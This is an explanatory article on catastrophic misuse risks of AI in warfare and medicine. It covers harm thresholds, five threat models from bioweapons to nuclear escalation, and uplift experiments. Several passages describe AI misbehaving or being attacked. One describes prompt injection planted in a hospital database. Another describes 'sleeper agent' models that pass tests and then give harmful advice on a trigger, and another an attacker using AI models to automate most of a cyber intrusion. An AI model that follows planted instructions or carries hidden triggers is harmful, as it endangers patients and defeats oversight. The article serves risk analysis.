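# Catastrophic misuse risks of advanced AI in warfare and medicine

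## What catastrophic misuse means, and why warfare and medicine raise the stakes

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI system to cause harm far beyond that of ordinary crimes and accidents. Discussion centres on general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task. Narrow AI, built for one task such as reading a scan, can also be misused to do damage. Warfare and medicine stand out because people in both fields already act on AI output when lives depend on the decision. Officers consult software that proposes targets, and patients describe their symptoms to chatbots. Medicine also matters because the biology behind vaccines and drugs includes knowledge that someone could use to make a weapon.

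### Misuse, reckless use and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person, group or state uses an AI system to cause harm, or knowingly uses it in breach of the law or of its intended purpose. A commander misuses AI by having it pick out civilians for attack. An intruder misuses it by planting hidden instructions in a hospital database so that an AI assistant reading the records gives doctors false advice, an attack known as prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) rates such attacks as particularly hard to defend against, because the malicious text is in material that neither the developer nor the user controls.

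Reckless use means using AI without the checks that the stakes require, but without intending unlawful harm. A doctor who prescribes a chatbot's suggested dose without looking it up is reckless. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) warn that speeding up targeting with AI encourages officers to rely on unverified output. They cite press reports, rather than military records, that systems designed to generate large numbers of targets in Gaza contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm.

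Malfunction is harm from a system that errs or acts against instructions without anyone misusing it. An example in warfare is a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant and fires. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a medical example in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, where machine translation turned a statement that a patient had received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

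That mistranslation also shows how little separates malfunction, recklessness and misuse, since the same output can be any of the three depending on what people knew and what they checked. If the clinic had tested the tool on medical Tigrinya and found no such fault, the error was a malfunction. If the clinic skipped the tests, its use of the tool was reckless. If the supplier had forbidden clinical use and the manager knew it, the clinic misused the tool.

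The Gaza reports raise the same difficulty. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. An officer who approves a target without checking it because he trusts the software is reckless, but if he knows that his approval breaches the duty of precaution, he is misusing the system. Outsiders rarely have evidence of what he knew. A system's purpose can also change. Project Maven, a US military system, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that after such a change, the legal review that approved a system may no longer cover its use.

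Recklessness is easy to miss in official classifications of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put excessive trust in AI under systemic risks. Someone who read only their chapter on malicious use would miss the officer and the doctor who failed to check the AI's output.

### Thresholds of catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, deals with developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. An earlier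 draft of the bill, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, had set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 100 people.

Numbers alone do not satisfy the California definition. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
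- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a US officer lawfully approved a strike on the advice of software and 60 civilians died, the event would fall outside the definition even though the death toll passes the threshold. Thousands of harmful prescriptions in separate consultations would also fall outside it, because they are not a single incident and are not among the listed acts.

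Researchers on global catastrophic risks, who study threats to humanity as a whole, use a far higher threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses would count, that ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars would not, and that the range between was vague. Ten million is 200,000 times California's threshold of 50. Their definition covers any cause, so a pandemic or nuclear war on that scale would qualify no matter who started it. Conventional air strikes would be very unlikely to reach that scale, however badly an army chose its targets.

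Engineers use "catastrophic" for much smaller events, even a single death. Assaad and Dorsey call weapons safety-critical because their failure can have catastrophic outcomes, including death, serious injury and severe damage to property or the environment.

International assessments tend to use "catastrophic" without giving a number. The United Nations panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and its examples range from fraud to biotechnology. Bengio and colleagues apply the word to outcomes as extreme as human extinction. Their glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but has no entry for "catastrophic". Two experts can therefore agree that a catastrophe is plausible even if one means 50 deaths and the other means human extinction.

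### Software that advises, weapons that act

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It uses target profiles programmed in advance and need not contain AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes, for example, that some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system only informs a human. It may flag relevant intelligence, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets.

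Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can be used in all four, though using them to set goals is probably still more an aspiration than a practice.

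The two technologies also differ in how an error leads to a death. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a target, it attacks unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must first believe the output and then act on it. That person is the safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens it. If an officer approves every recommendation, the system's output effectively determines the decision, even though the officer formally has the authority. Some equipment can switch between the two roles. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

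### Medicine as a workplace and as a science

AI enters medicine first through patient care, where doctors use it to write notes or read images and patients consult it directly. Harm would come from bad advice that reaches many people, staff who stop checking its output, or an attacker who corrupts a system that a hospital relies on.

The other route is through research. Medical biology is dual use, meaning that the knowledge and tools used to develop treatments can also be used to cause disease. The worrying user here is someone who wants a weapon, rather than a patient or doctor. The central question is uplift, meaning how much AI adds to that person's ability beyond what the internet and other available tools already provide. A chatbot could be dangerous in one of these roles and harmless in the other, since better knowledge of disease makes it a safer adviser to patients but may also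 make it more useful to an attacker.

Open-weight models intensify this conflict. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can run a copy. A hospital may want such a model because patient data can stay in the building and the supplier cannot revoke access. Malicious users benefit from the same independence. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and that users can strip its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. Closed models give the developer more control, but the United Nations panel judges that even this control is currently not enough to prevent misuse.

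### Four factors that set the stakes

The harm that AI could do in either field depends on how able the system is, how widely people deploy it, how severe one wrong action is, and whether errors are correlated. An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Patients hold 10 million consultations a week with a medical chatbot, each with one answer, and 1 answer in 10,000 contains a serious error. The expected number of serious errors is

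10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 a week.

A system that is right 99.99% of the time still produces a thousand dangerous answers every week, because so many people use it.

A more capable model makes fewer errors per answer, but people may also use it more and check it less. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors a week. If a new version halves the error rate but its reputation triples its use, the total rises to 1,500. Now suppose doctors review every answer from the original model. If they catch 90% of the errors, 100 a week reach patients, but if automation bias means they catch only half, 500 do. Ability is also hard to judge from test scores. Leading models now pass medical examinations, yet Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

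Errors in the two fields differ in severity. Many serious medical errors are reversible, and a pharmacist or a second doctor may still notice them. Bombing the wrong house cannot be undone and may kill a whole family, so a targeting system with a few thousand outputs can do as much harm as a chatbot with millions. With a biological weapon, severity matters more than anything else, including the average number of errors per week, because a single success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

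Correlated errors can make the worst case much worse without changing the average. If the 1,000 weekly errors in the example occur independently, the standard deviation is about 32, and almost every week has between 900 and 1,100 errors. Suppose instead that the chatbot works perfectly in 99 weeks out of 100, and that in the remaining week a faulty update makes 1 answer in 100 seriously wrong. The long-run average is still 1,000 errors a week, but the bad week has 100,000, more than hospitals could handle. An attacker would try to cause this kind of failure by looking for a weakness that all users of a system share.

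Little is known about how correlated real failures would be. Bengio and colleagues reason that AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, may fail together if they run on the same underlying model, but find little evidence of this so far in deployed systems. Market concentration gives some grounds for concern, as the United Nations panel reports that the three largest suppliers hold over 60% of the market for access to such models. Some developers also serve both fields. Assaad and Dorsey list OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that have partnered with the US military or its allies, and all three also run chatbots for the public.

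### The scale of use

In July 2026 the United Nations panel estimated that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had estimated at least 700 million for leading systems. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because no supplier publishes a count that covers all platforms. Use also varies widely, from more than half the population in some countries to probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

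According to the panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. "Wellness" may include much that doctors wouldn't consider medicine, but the figure still means that general-purpose systems already answer health questions on an enormous scale, even if they weren't designed for diagnosis. Narrow medical AI works on a smaller scale, usually inside a health service. In India, it has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease. Over 3 million scientists use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold.

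Public knowledge of military AI use comes from reported cases, because there are no user statistics like those for chatbots. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of decision-support systems in the Russia–Ukraine war and in Gaza, where the best known are Lavender and Gospel. They also cite NATO's announcement in April 2025 that it had acquired an AI-enabled warfighting system. In November 2025, Assaad and Dorsey described AI as increasingly part of intelligence, surveillance, targeting and logistics in militaries worldwide. These accounts show that military use has spread, but they don't include the number of strikes that involve AI, which a calculation like the one for the chatbot would need.

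### What the evidence can establish

Theory can show that a route from misuse to mass death is coherent and which steps an attacker would have to complete, but not how likely anyone is to complete them. Controlled experiments come closer to measuring AI's own contribution. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Because researchers cannot ethically let participants carry out a real attack, they use substitute tasks. Their results are also specific to the model they tested, which its developer may replace within months.

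Records of use document what happened in real wars and clinics, including the confusion that laboratory tests remove. But they lack a comparison group, and armies and companies decide much of what outsiders learn. They are also weak evidence about rare events. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate, three years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one a year.

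Developers can test models before release and see how customers use them, so their findings have a value that no outside study can match. But they also have a commercial interest in the results, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. When a company reports that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it means that its tests did not settle whether the capability exists.

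Expert forecasts give probabilities for events that have never happened, which historical records cannot do. These forecasts reflect informed opinion at a given date. If experts expect an event once in a century, it would take centuries to test how well they predict it.

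## How misuse could lead to mass deaths

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a catastrophe only if they agree on what would happen in it. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which sets out who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Five threat models describe how AI in warfare and medicine could lead to mass deaths: a biological or chemical attack, a war that escalates faster than leaders can judge it, unlawful killing with mass target lists or autonomous weapons, an attack that disables hospitals, and sabotage of a clinical system that many hospitals share.

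Some of these scenarios fall outside narrower definitions of misuse. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, define misuse as a use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Under this definition, an army that kills civilians with a system built for that purpose would not be misusing it. They treat structural risk, the unintended effects of AI on society at large, as a separate category. A war that breaks out because both sides have sped up their decisions is closer to that category, since neither side needs to use its software for a forbidden purpose. They report that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such scenarios are.

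### Biological and chemical weapons

The attacker could be a state, a non-state group or a lone individual, and would generally have to plan the attack, acquire materials, produce the weapon, prepare it for use and release it. AI could advise on any of these steps, though it may lower the barriers at some stages more than at others, according to a University of Cambridge overview of AI-enabled biological threats. Discussion of deaths in the millions centres on biology because a contagious disease can spread without further action by the attacker, whereas a chemical weapon harms people near the place of release.

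The steps form a chain, and failure at any one of them stops the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps and that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If AI raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 6%. If it raises all five steps to 90%, the overall chance is 59%. An AI model that helps greatly with planning but not with laboratory work therefore slightly less than doubles the overall chance, while equal help at every step multiplies it by almost 19. Testing only one step can't show which case applies.

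Real steps are not independent, mainly because the same people carry them out. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90% chance of success at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but a randomly chosen group now has about a 30% chance of completing all five, and nearly all of the groups that succeed are competent ones. Multiplying the averages can therefore badly understate the risk when skill varies widely between groups.

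Other links between steps hinder the attacker. A police raid can end every stage at once. A small early fault may surface only later, when the work is hard to repeat. Buying better equipment to make production easier may attract attention. Because the steps are linked, multiplying separate probability estimates for each one does not give a credible probability of an attack.

A state has laboratories, money and years to work, so AI advice would probably add less to its abilities than to those of an untrained group, though it might save time or make up for a shortage of specialists. States are held back by the danger of retaliation and of an epidemic that could spread back to their own population, and AI removes neither danger.

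### Laboratory skill and AI coaching

Much of the disagreement about non-state groups concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a task and cannot fully put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that assessments of AI overemphasize written information. Since the 1980s, she observes, commentators have predicted that each new biotechnology would let untrained people make weapons. In her account, the main obstacles have been building up skill, adapting methods to local conditions and integrating the stages of the work.

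Her evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A Russian institute designed two biological weapons and sent extensive protocols and samples to other state facilities for production. Staff there could not make the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. At a plant in Kazakhstan, production took five years. The designers filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

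Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several places where tacit knowledge is held. Individuals have habits that they may not know are essential. A team has communal knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to vanish when the team splits up. Organisations have ways of working that help people learn or keep them from learning, and secrecy makes learning harder. If she is right, a lone attacker with excellent instructions would still lack most of what a successful programme needs.

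Anthropic, which develops general-purpose AI models, says that a sufficiently advanced model, unlike a website, could help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong and supply knowledge that is otherwise tacit. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) question whether tacit knowledge is the barrier that others take it to be. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and they identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance for a demanding biological task. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

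However, accurate answers are weaker evidence than a completed task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner cannot recognise an error in AI advice, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone the skill to follow them. An expert could spot the error but would still have to test the correction in a laboratory. In her view, AI troubleshooting helps people who already have much of the required ability.

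The Soviet plant's experience does not settle the matter, because its staff had documents but no adviser who could answer questions at any hour. Experienced colleagues filled the gaps in their knowledge when they arrived. An AI coach is somewhere between a document and a colleague working alongside them, and the dispute is largely about which it resembles more. Uplift trials test this more directly than a conversation with a chatbot can.

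### Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Few such attacks by non-state actors are on record. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state one discovered to date. He counts it and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. That count would not include secret attempts that failed early.

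Aum's biological attacks failed. Its lead biologist had the wrong specialism, production went badly, and its release devices did not work as intended. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. Aum's chemical attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which describes a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Fox News reports 13 dead and more than 6,000 injured in Tokyo alone.

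Comparing the two efforts, Danzig said that biology required "a hands-on feel", whereas a chemist with suitable training could follow a recipe. In the coaching dispute, this supports the tacit-knowledge argument for biology and weakens it for chemistry. But the comparison is based on a single group, and a group with a better biologist might have had a different result.

Aum also kept trying, and persistence can raise the odds of completing a chain of steps as much as better advice can. In the invented example above, a group that can attempt each step three times, with an independent 50% chance each time, has an 87.5% chance of completing a given step and a 51% chance of completing all five. Fox News quotes a similar point from Danzig's study: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". AI might shorten each round of trial and error, but a long project also gives the police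 more chances to intervene. Japanese law enforcement was "remarkably lax", according to the study, yet even occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times, according to CNAS.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed far fewer people than a catastrophe would. Between 4 October and 20 November 2001, 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The same report says the US Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, having concluded that a scientist at a US Army infectious-disease institute acted alone. But FOX 10 Phoenix's *Decades after anthrax attacks, some still wonder* cites ProPublica reporting that some of the government's scientific consultants wonder whether the killer is still free.

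If the official conclusion is correct, the attacker was already an expert who needed little help, and the case shows the danger from skilled insiders rather than from novices whom AI might assist. Two programmes are too few to estimate a rate, and both predate modern AI. But at least one group spent years trying to kill very large numbers of people, so a lack of intent can't fully explain why there has been no mass-casualty biological attack.

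### War that escalates too fast

Nuclear-armed states already have the means to kill millions, and AI could alter the decision to use them. Political leaders and commanders may misuse AI recklessly rather than maliciously. In a typical scenario, software reports or predicts an attack during a crisis between two of these states. Leaders have little time to check the warning, and one side strikes. The other side retaliates, and each further strike leaves less time for judgement.

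*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a conflict to become nuclear. A state may escalate deliberately, inadvertently by crossing a line it did not know its rival had drawn, or accidentally through a mistaken or unauthorised act. AI outside the nuclear forces can contribute to all three, because conventional and nuclear weapons often share equipment. For example, a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both could look to the satellite's owner like the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

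According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and choose a response. Manoeuvring missiles with AI-enabled guidance can avoid detection for longer and cut that time to less than ten minutes. Leaders under time pressure also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous options that US officials considered came up in the first days, and the officials had time to discard them.

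The pressure differs between countries. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes of an attack warning, before any missile lands. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect a false warning to be less dangerous in China and India because preparing a launch would take time.

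#### False warnings and fear of being late

A false warning does the most damage when leaders already expect an attack. Suppose a system raises the alarm on 99% of days with a real attack and on 1 in 1,000 days without one. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being genuine. If leaders in a crisis believe the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, they should be about 91% sure that the same alarm is genuine. If fear has led them to overestimate the chance of an attack, they will also be too confident in the alarm.

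Human doubt has sometimes interrupted this sequence. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm. Chernavskikh and Palayer use his case to argue that software cannot yet exercise such doubt and is poor at inferring intentions, which matter more in a crisis than physical quantities such as a missile's path. People would remain in the decision chain, but automation bias and opaque recommendations could stop them from doing what Petrov did. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots.

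An outsider could also try to provoke a war. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* includes a fabricated nuclear threat among the ways AI could destabilise deterrence. AI-generated images have already deceived leaders on a smaller scale. AI Frontiers reports that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images online and promoted them.

Fear of acting too late can push both sides in a nuclear crisis towards a first strike. A leader who is sure that enough weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, so every nuclear power has to assume a greater risk of losing its arsenal. Waiting then looks more dangerous, and a rival that expects this reaction has a reason to strike first. Even a false belief that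 AI can find the weapons can start this cycle.

The cycle depends on vulnerable arsenals, and the largest ones are hard to destroy. Chernavskikh and Palayer judge that key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces could probably still survive a first strike in the near term, because an attacker would have to hit submarines, silos and airbases at about the same time. Smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, have less protection. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about these states than about a surprise attack that disarms Russia or the United States.

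#### Delegation and better information

Some theorists also worry that a government might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers considers this very unlikely because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, have little wish to give up the gravest decision they could face. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Published requests would not reveal a secret project, however.

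One theoretical reason to delegate anyway is to make nuclear threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work in which automated systems could do this by reducing human control. An opponent may be less willing to attack if it believes that nobody can call off the response. But reducing human control in this way also removes the person who might notice a false alarm. Games in which language models play national leaders offer some evidence on how such systems might behave, but they can't show whether a real government would accept that risk to make its threats more credible.

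Better information could instead calm a crisis. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. In the crisis example, if a second, independent system with the same error rates detected nothing after the first raised the alarm, the probability of a real attack would fall from 91% to about 9%. The second result would be much weaker evidence if both systems relied on the same model or the same corrupted data. It would also have to arrive before leaders felt obliged to act, so the effect of AI depends partly on whether governments use the time it saves to check the warning or to strike sooner.

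### Mass target lists and autonomous weapons

In the third threat model, an armed force or government kills large numbers of people unlawfully, with software choosing many of the victims. The force gathers data on a population, sets criteria for targets, generates a list, approves it and carries out the attacks. With AI, the early steps take much less work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how such a system could combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. The system narrows the options before an officer sees them.

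A target list can be mostly wrong even if the system that produces it seems accurate. Suppose 1 million adults live in a city and 10,000 of them are fighters. If software flags 90% of the fighters and only 2% of the civilians, the list contains 9,000 fighters and 19,800 civilians, so more than two thirds of the people on it are civilians. Staff who spend 20 seconds on each name can approve all 28,800 in 160 hours, but investigating each person for two hours would take 57,600 hours, or about a year of work for 29 people.

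AI targeting could cause mass deaths through recklessness or intent. An army in a hurry might skip the checks and trust the software. A commander who wanted a longer target list could loosen the criteria, knowing that most of the added names would be civilians, and still describe the result as intelligence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could also corrupt training data or feed a system false sensor readings. They add that AI may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating expected civilian deaths when a higher figure would complicate the mission.

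A longer list of targets does not by itself cause more deaths, because aircraft, munitions and crews limit the number of strikes. A careful force could also use the same software to spare civilians. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the system shows that the available weapon has a larger blast radius, so that the commander and a military lawyer can weigh the added danger. Whether AI increases unlawful killing therefore depends heavily on the limits commanders set and the time they allow for review.

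An attacker would need fewer people with autonomous weapons, because one operator could launch many of them. An error in a shared target profile would affect every weapon that used it, whereas human soldiers given the same bad order may interpret it differently or question it. The weapons would still have to be built, fuelled or charged, transported and brought through the enemy's defences. Identifying the right person in a crowd is also much harder than recognising a ship at sea.

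A government already has identity records and tax files on its own people, and often camera networks. It could use AI to search them for members of an opposition movement or an ethnic group. Mass killing has usually required many officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, warn the victims or give evidence afterwards. With autonomous weapons, a ruler would need fewer people to cooperate.

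Past massacres are a reason not to overstate AI's importance to mass killing. Governments have carried them out with rifles and paper registers, and have often found enough willing killers. AI would matter most to a ruler whose troops would refuse to shoot, and even that ruler would depend on engineers and technicians to keep the AI systems running.

### Disabled hospitals and medical supply

Criminals seeking a ransom, or a state at war, could attack hospitals through their computers. The attacker has to break into a network, reach the systems used for patient care and keep them out of action long enough for patients to suffer. Patients die because care is delayed when ambulances travel further, laboratories cannot return results, and doctors cannot see allergies and current prescriptions. An attack on a drug manufacturer or distributor takes longer to hurt patients because pharmacies hold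 stock, but it can affect hospitals whose own networks are secure.

AI could help an attacker find weaknesses, write malicious code and work on many targets at once. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which an AI developer said an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. If skilled labour limits how many hospitals a gang can attack in the same week, this automation lets it attack more.

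The number of hospitals that fail at once matters because hospitals can take one another's patients. In a region with 20 hospitals, each might treat 100 emergency patients a day and have room for 10 more. If one closed, the other 19 would have 190 spare places for its 100 patients. If five closed, 500 patients would need care elsewhere and the remaining 15 hospitals would have only 150 spare places, leaving 350 people a day without a place.

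Cyberattacks on hospitals have occurred, but the deaths they cause are hard to count because many of the patients were already gravely ill. Staff can return to paper records, postpone routine operations and restore systems from backups, which usually keeps the worst period short. Criminals have reasons for restraint, since they want payment and mass deaths would bring a far larger police response. A hostile state may not share those reasons, particularly during a war, when hospitals are also full of the wounded. Defenders can use the same AI capabilities to find and repair weaknesses first, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

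### Tampering with a shared clinical system

An attacker could corrupt the advice that an AI system gives hospital staff while the hospitals keep running. The attacker could be a disgruntled employee of the supplier, a criminal intruder or a foreign intelligence service. They would need access to something that many institutions share, such as a model, its training data or the channel for software updates. To cause mass deaths, the change must pass the supplier's tests, reach the hospitals, influence treatment and go unnoticed while the harm accumulates.

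AI is mainly the target in this threat model. A pharmacist can inspect the entries in a conventional drug database, but a large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that people cannot simply read. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that behave normally during tests but act against the operator's intent when a particular trigger occurs. They are concerned with military software, but the same method could in principle make a clinical model give bad advice only for patients with a certain combination of conditions. They cite research suggesting that this hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

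The more medical recommendations an attacker corrupts, the harder the attack is to hide. Suppose one AI system gives 500 hospitals a total of 100,000 dosing recommendations a day, and an attacker makes 1 in 1,000 dangerous. Of those 100 recommendations, staff catch 90, the other 10 reach patients, and one patient dies. At one death a day across 500 hospitals, the attack might go unnoticed for months, and it would kill 100 people in 100 days. If the attacker corrupted every recommendation instead, pharmacists across the country would notice within hours.

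Automation bias would lead staff to accept more of the bad recommendations. Hospitals with different suppliers, or with a separate rule-based check on maximum doses, would be much harder to harm at the same time. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, according to Bengio and colleagues, but nobody has established that tampering works in practice.

### The five routes compared

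The scales below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each route works. They cover what could happen if an attack or war went badly, not how likely that is.

| Route | Actor | Possible scale | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Lone attacker, non-state group or state | Chemical: tens to thousands of deaths. Biological: from a few deaths to millions if a contagious disease spreads | Historical attacks, uplift trials, developers' tests, expert forecasts |
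| War that escalates too fast | Political leaders and commanders; outsiders who fabricate a threat | Thousands of deaths in a conventional war; millions or more in a nuclear war | Theory of deterrence, past false alarms, war games, expert forecasts |
| Mass target lists and autonomous weapons | Armed forces; a government acting against its own people | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of deaths, possibly more over several years | Reports from current wars, experiments on target selection, history of mass killings |
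| Disabled hospitals or medical supply | Criminal groups and hostile states | A few deaths per attack; possibly thousands if many hospitals fail together | Records of cyberattacks, hospital data, tests of AI in cyberattacks |
| Tampering with a shared clinical system | Insiders, intruders and intelligence services | Tens to thousands of deaths, depending on how long the change goes unnoticed | Security experiments, clinical tests, records of software faults |

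## Experiments on help with biological and chemical weapons

Researchers test how much AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon in four main ways. They put written questions to a model, or have specialists try to draw dangerous help out of it and judge the answers, which is called red teaming. They also run two kinds of uplift study, which compare people with and without AI as they either write a plan or work with harmless material in a supervised laboratory. The tests closest to real work are also the slowest. The largest laboratory trial so far took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's authors.

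| Test | What it measures | What still separates it from a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model, or a person using one, picks the right answer | Knowing what to ask, and all physical work |
| Expert red teaming | The most that a specialist can get from a model | Whether a less skilled person could get the same help and use it |
| Planning trial | Whether AI improves a written plan | Whether the plan would work and its author could carry it out |
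| Laboratory trial with harmless material | Whether AI helps people complete bench work | Obtaining equipment and dangerous material, producing a weapon, releasing it and avoiding the police |

### Knowledge questions

SecureBio, a US biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats the score of Beam, an AI model, as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of an ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of what the report says are 279.

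An answer counts as right only if it picks out every true statement from a list of four to ten. With five statements, a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. This strict scoring helps explain why expert virologists averaged only about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists could consult any source except AI and colleagues, but had 15 to 30 minutes per question. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which puts the number of questions at 322.

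Zhang and colleagues tested how much AI helps people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, which a model's own score does not show. Of the 57 participants, ten from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computing tasks with either AI or the internet alone. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.

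On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and with AI they also did better than the experts. Those scores come from the group of ten, so they reflect many answers from few people. AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the work of finding the information, where AI would have helped most. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them.

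Chemistry has fewer published results than biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people who have a doctorate or equivalent experience. These people averaged 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Models first beat the biologists in 2024, and AISI described chemistry as catching up fast. If Danzig was right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe while biology requires hands-on practice, a knowledge score may be a better measure of real ability in chemistry than in biology. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested this.

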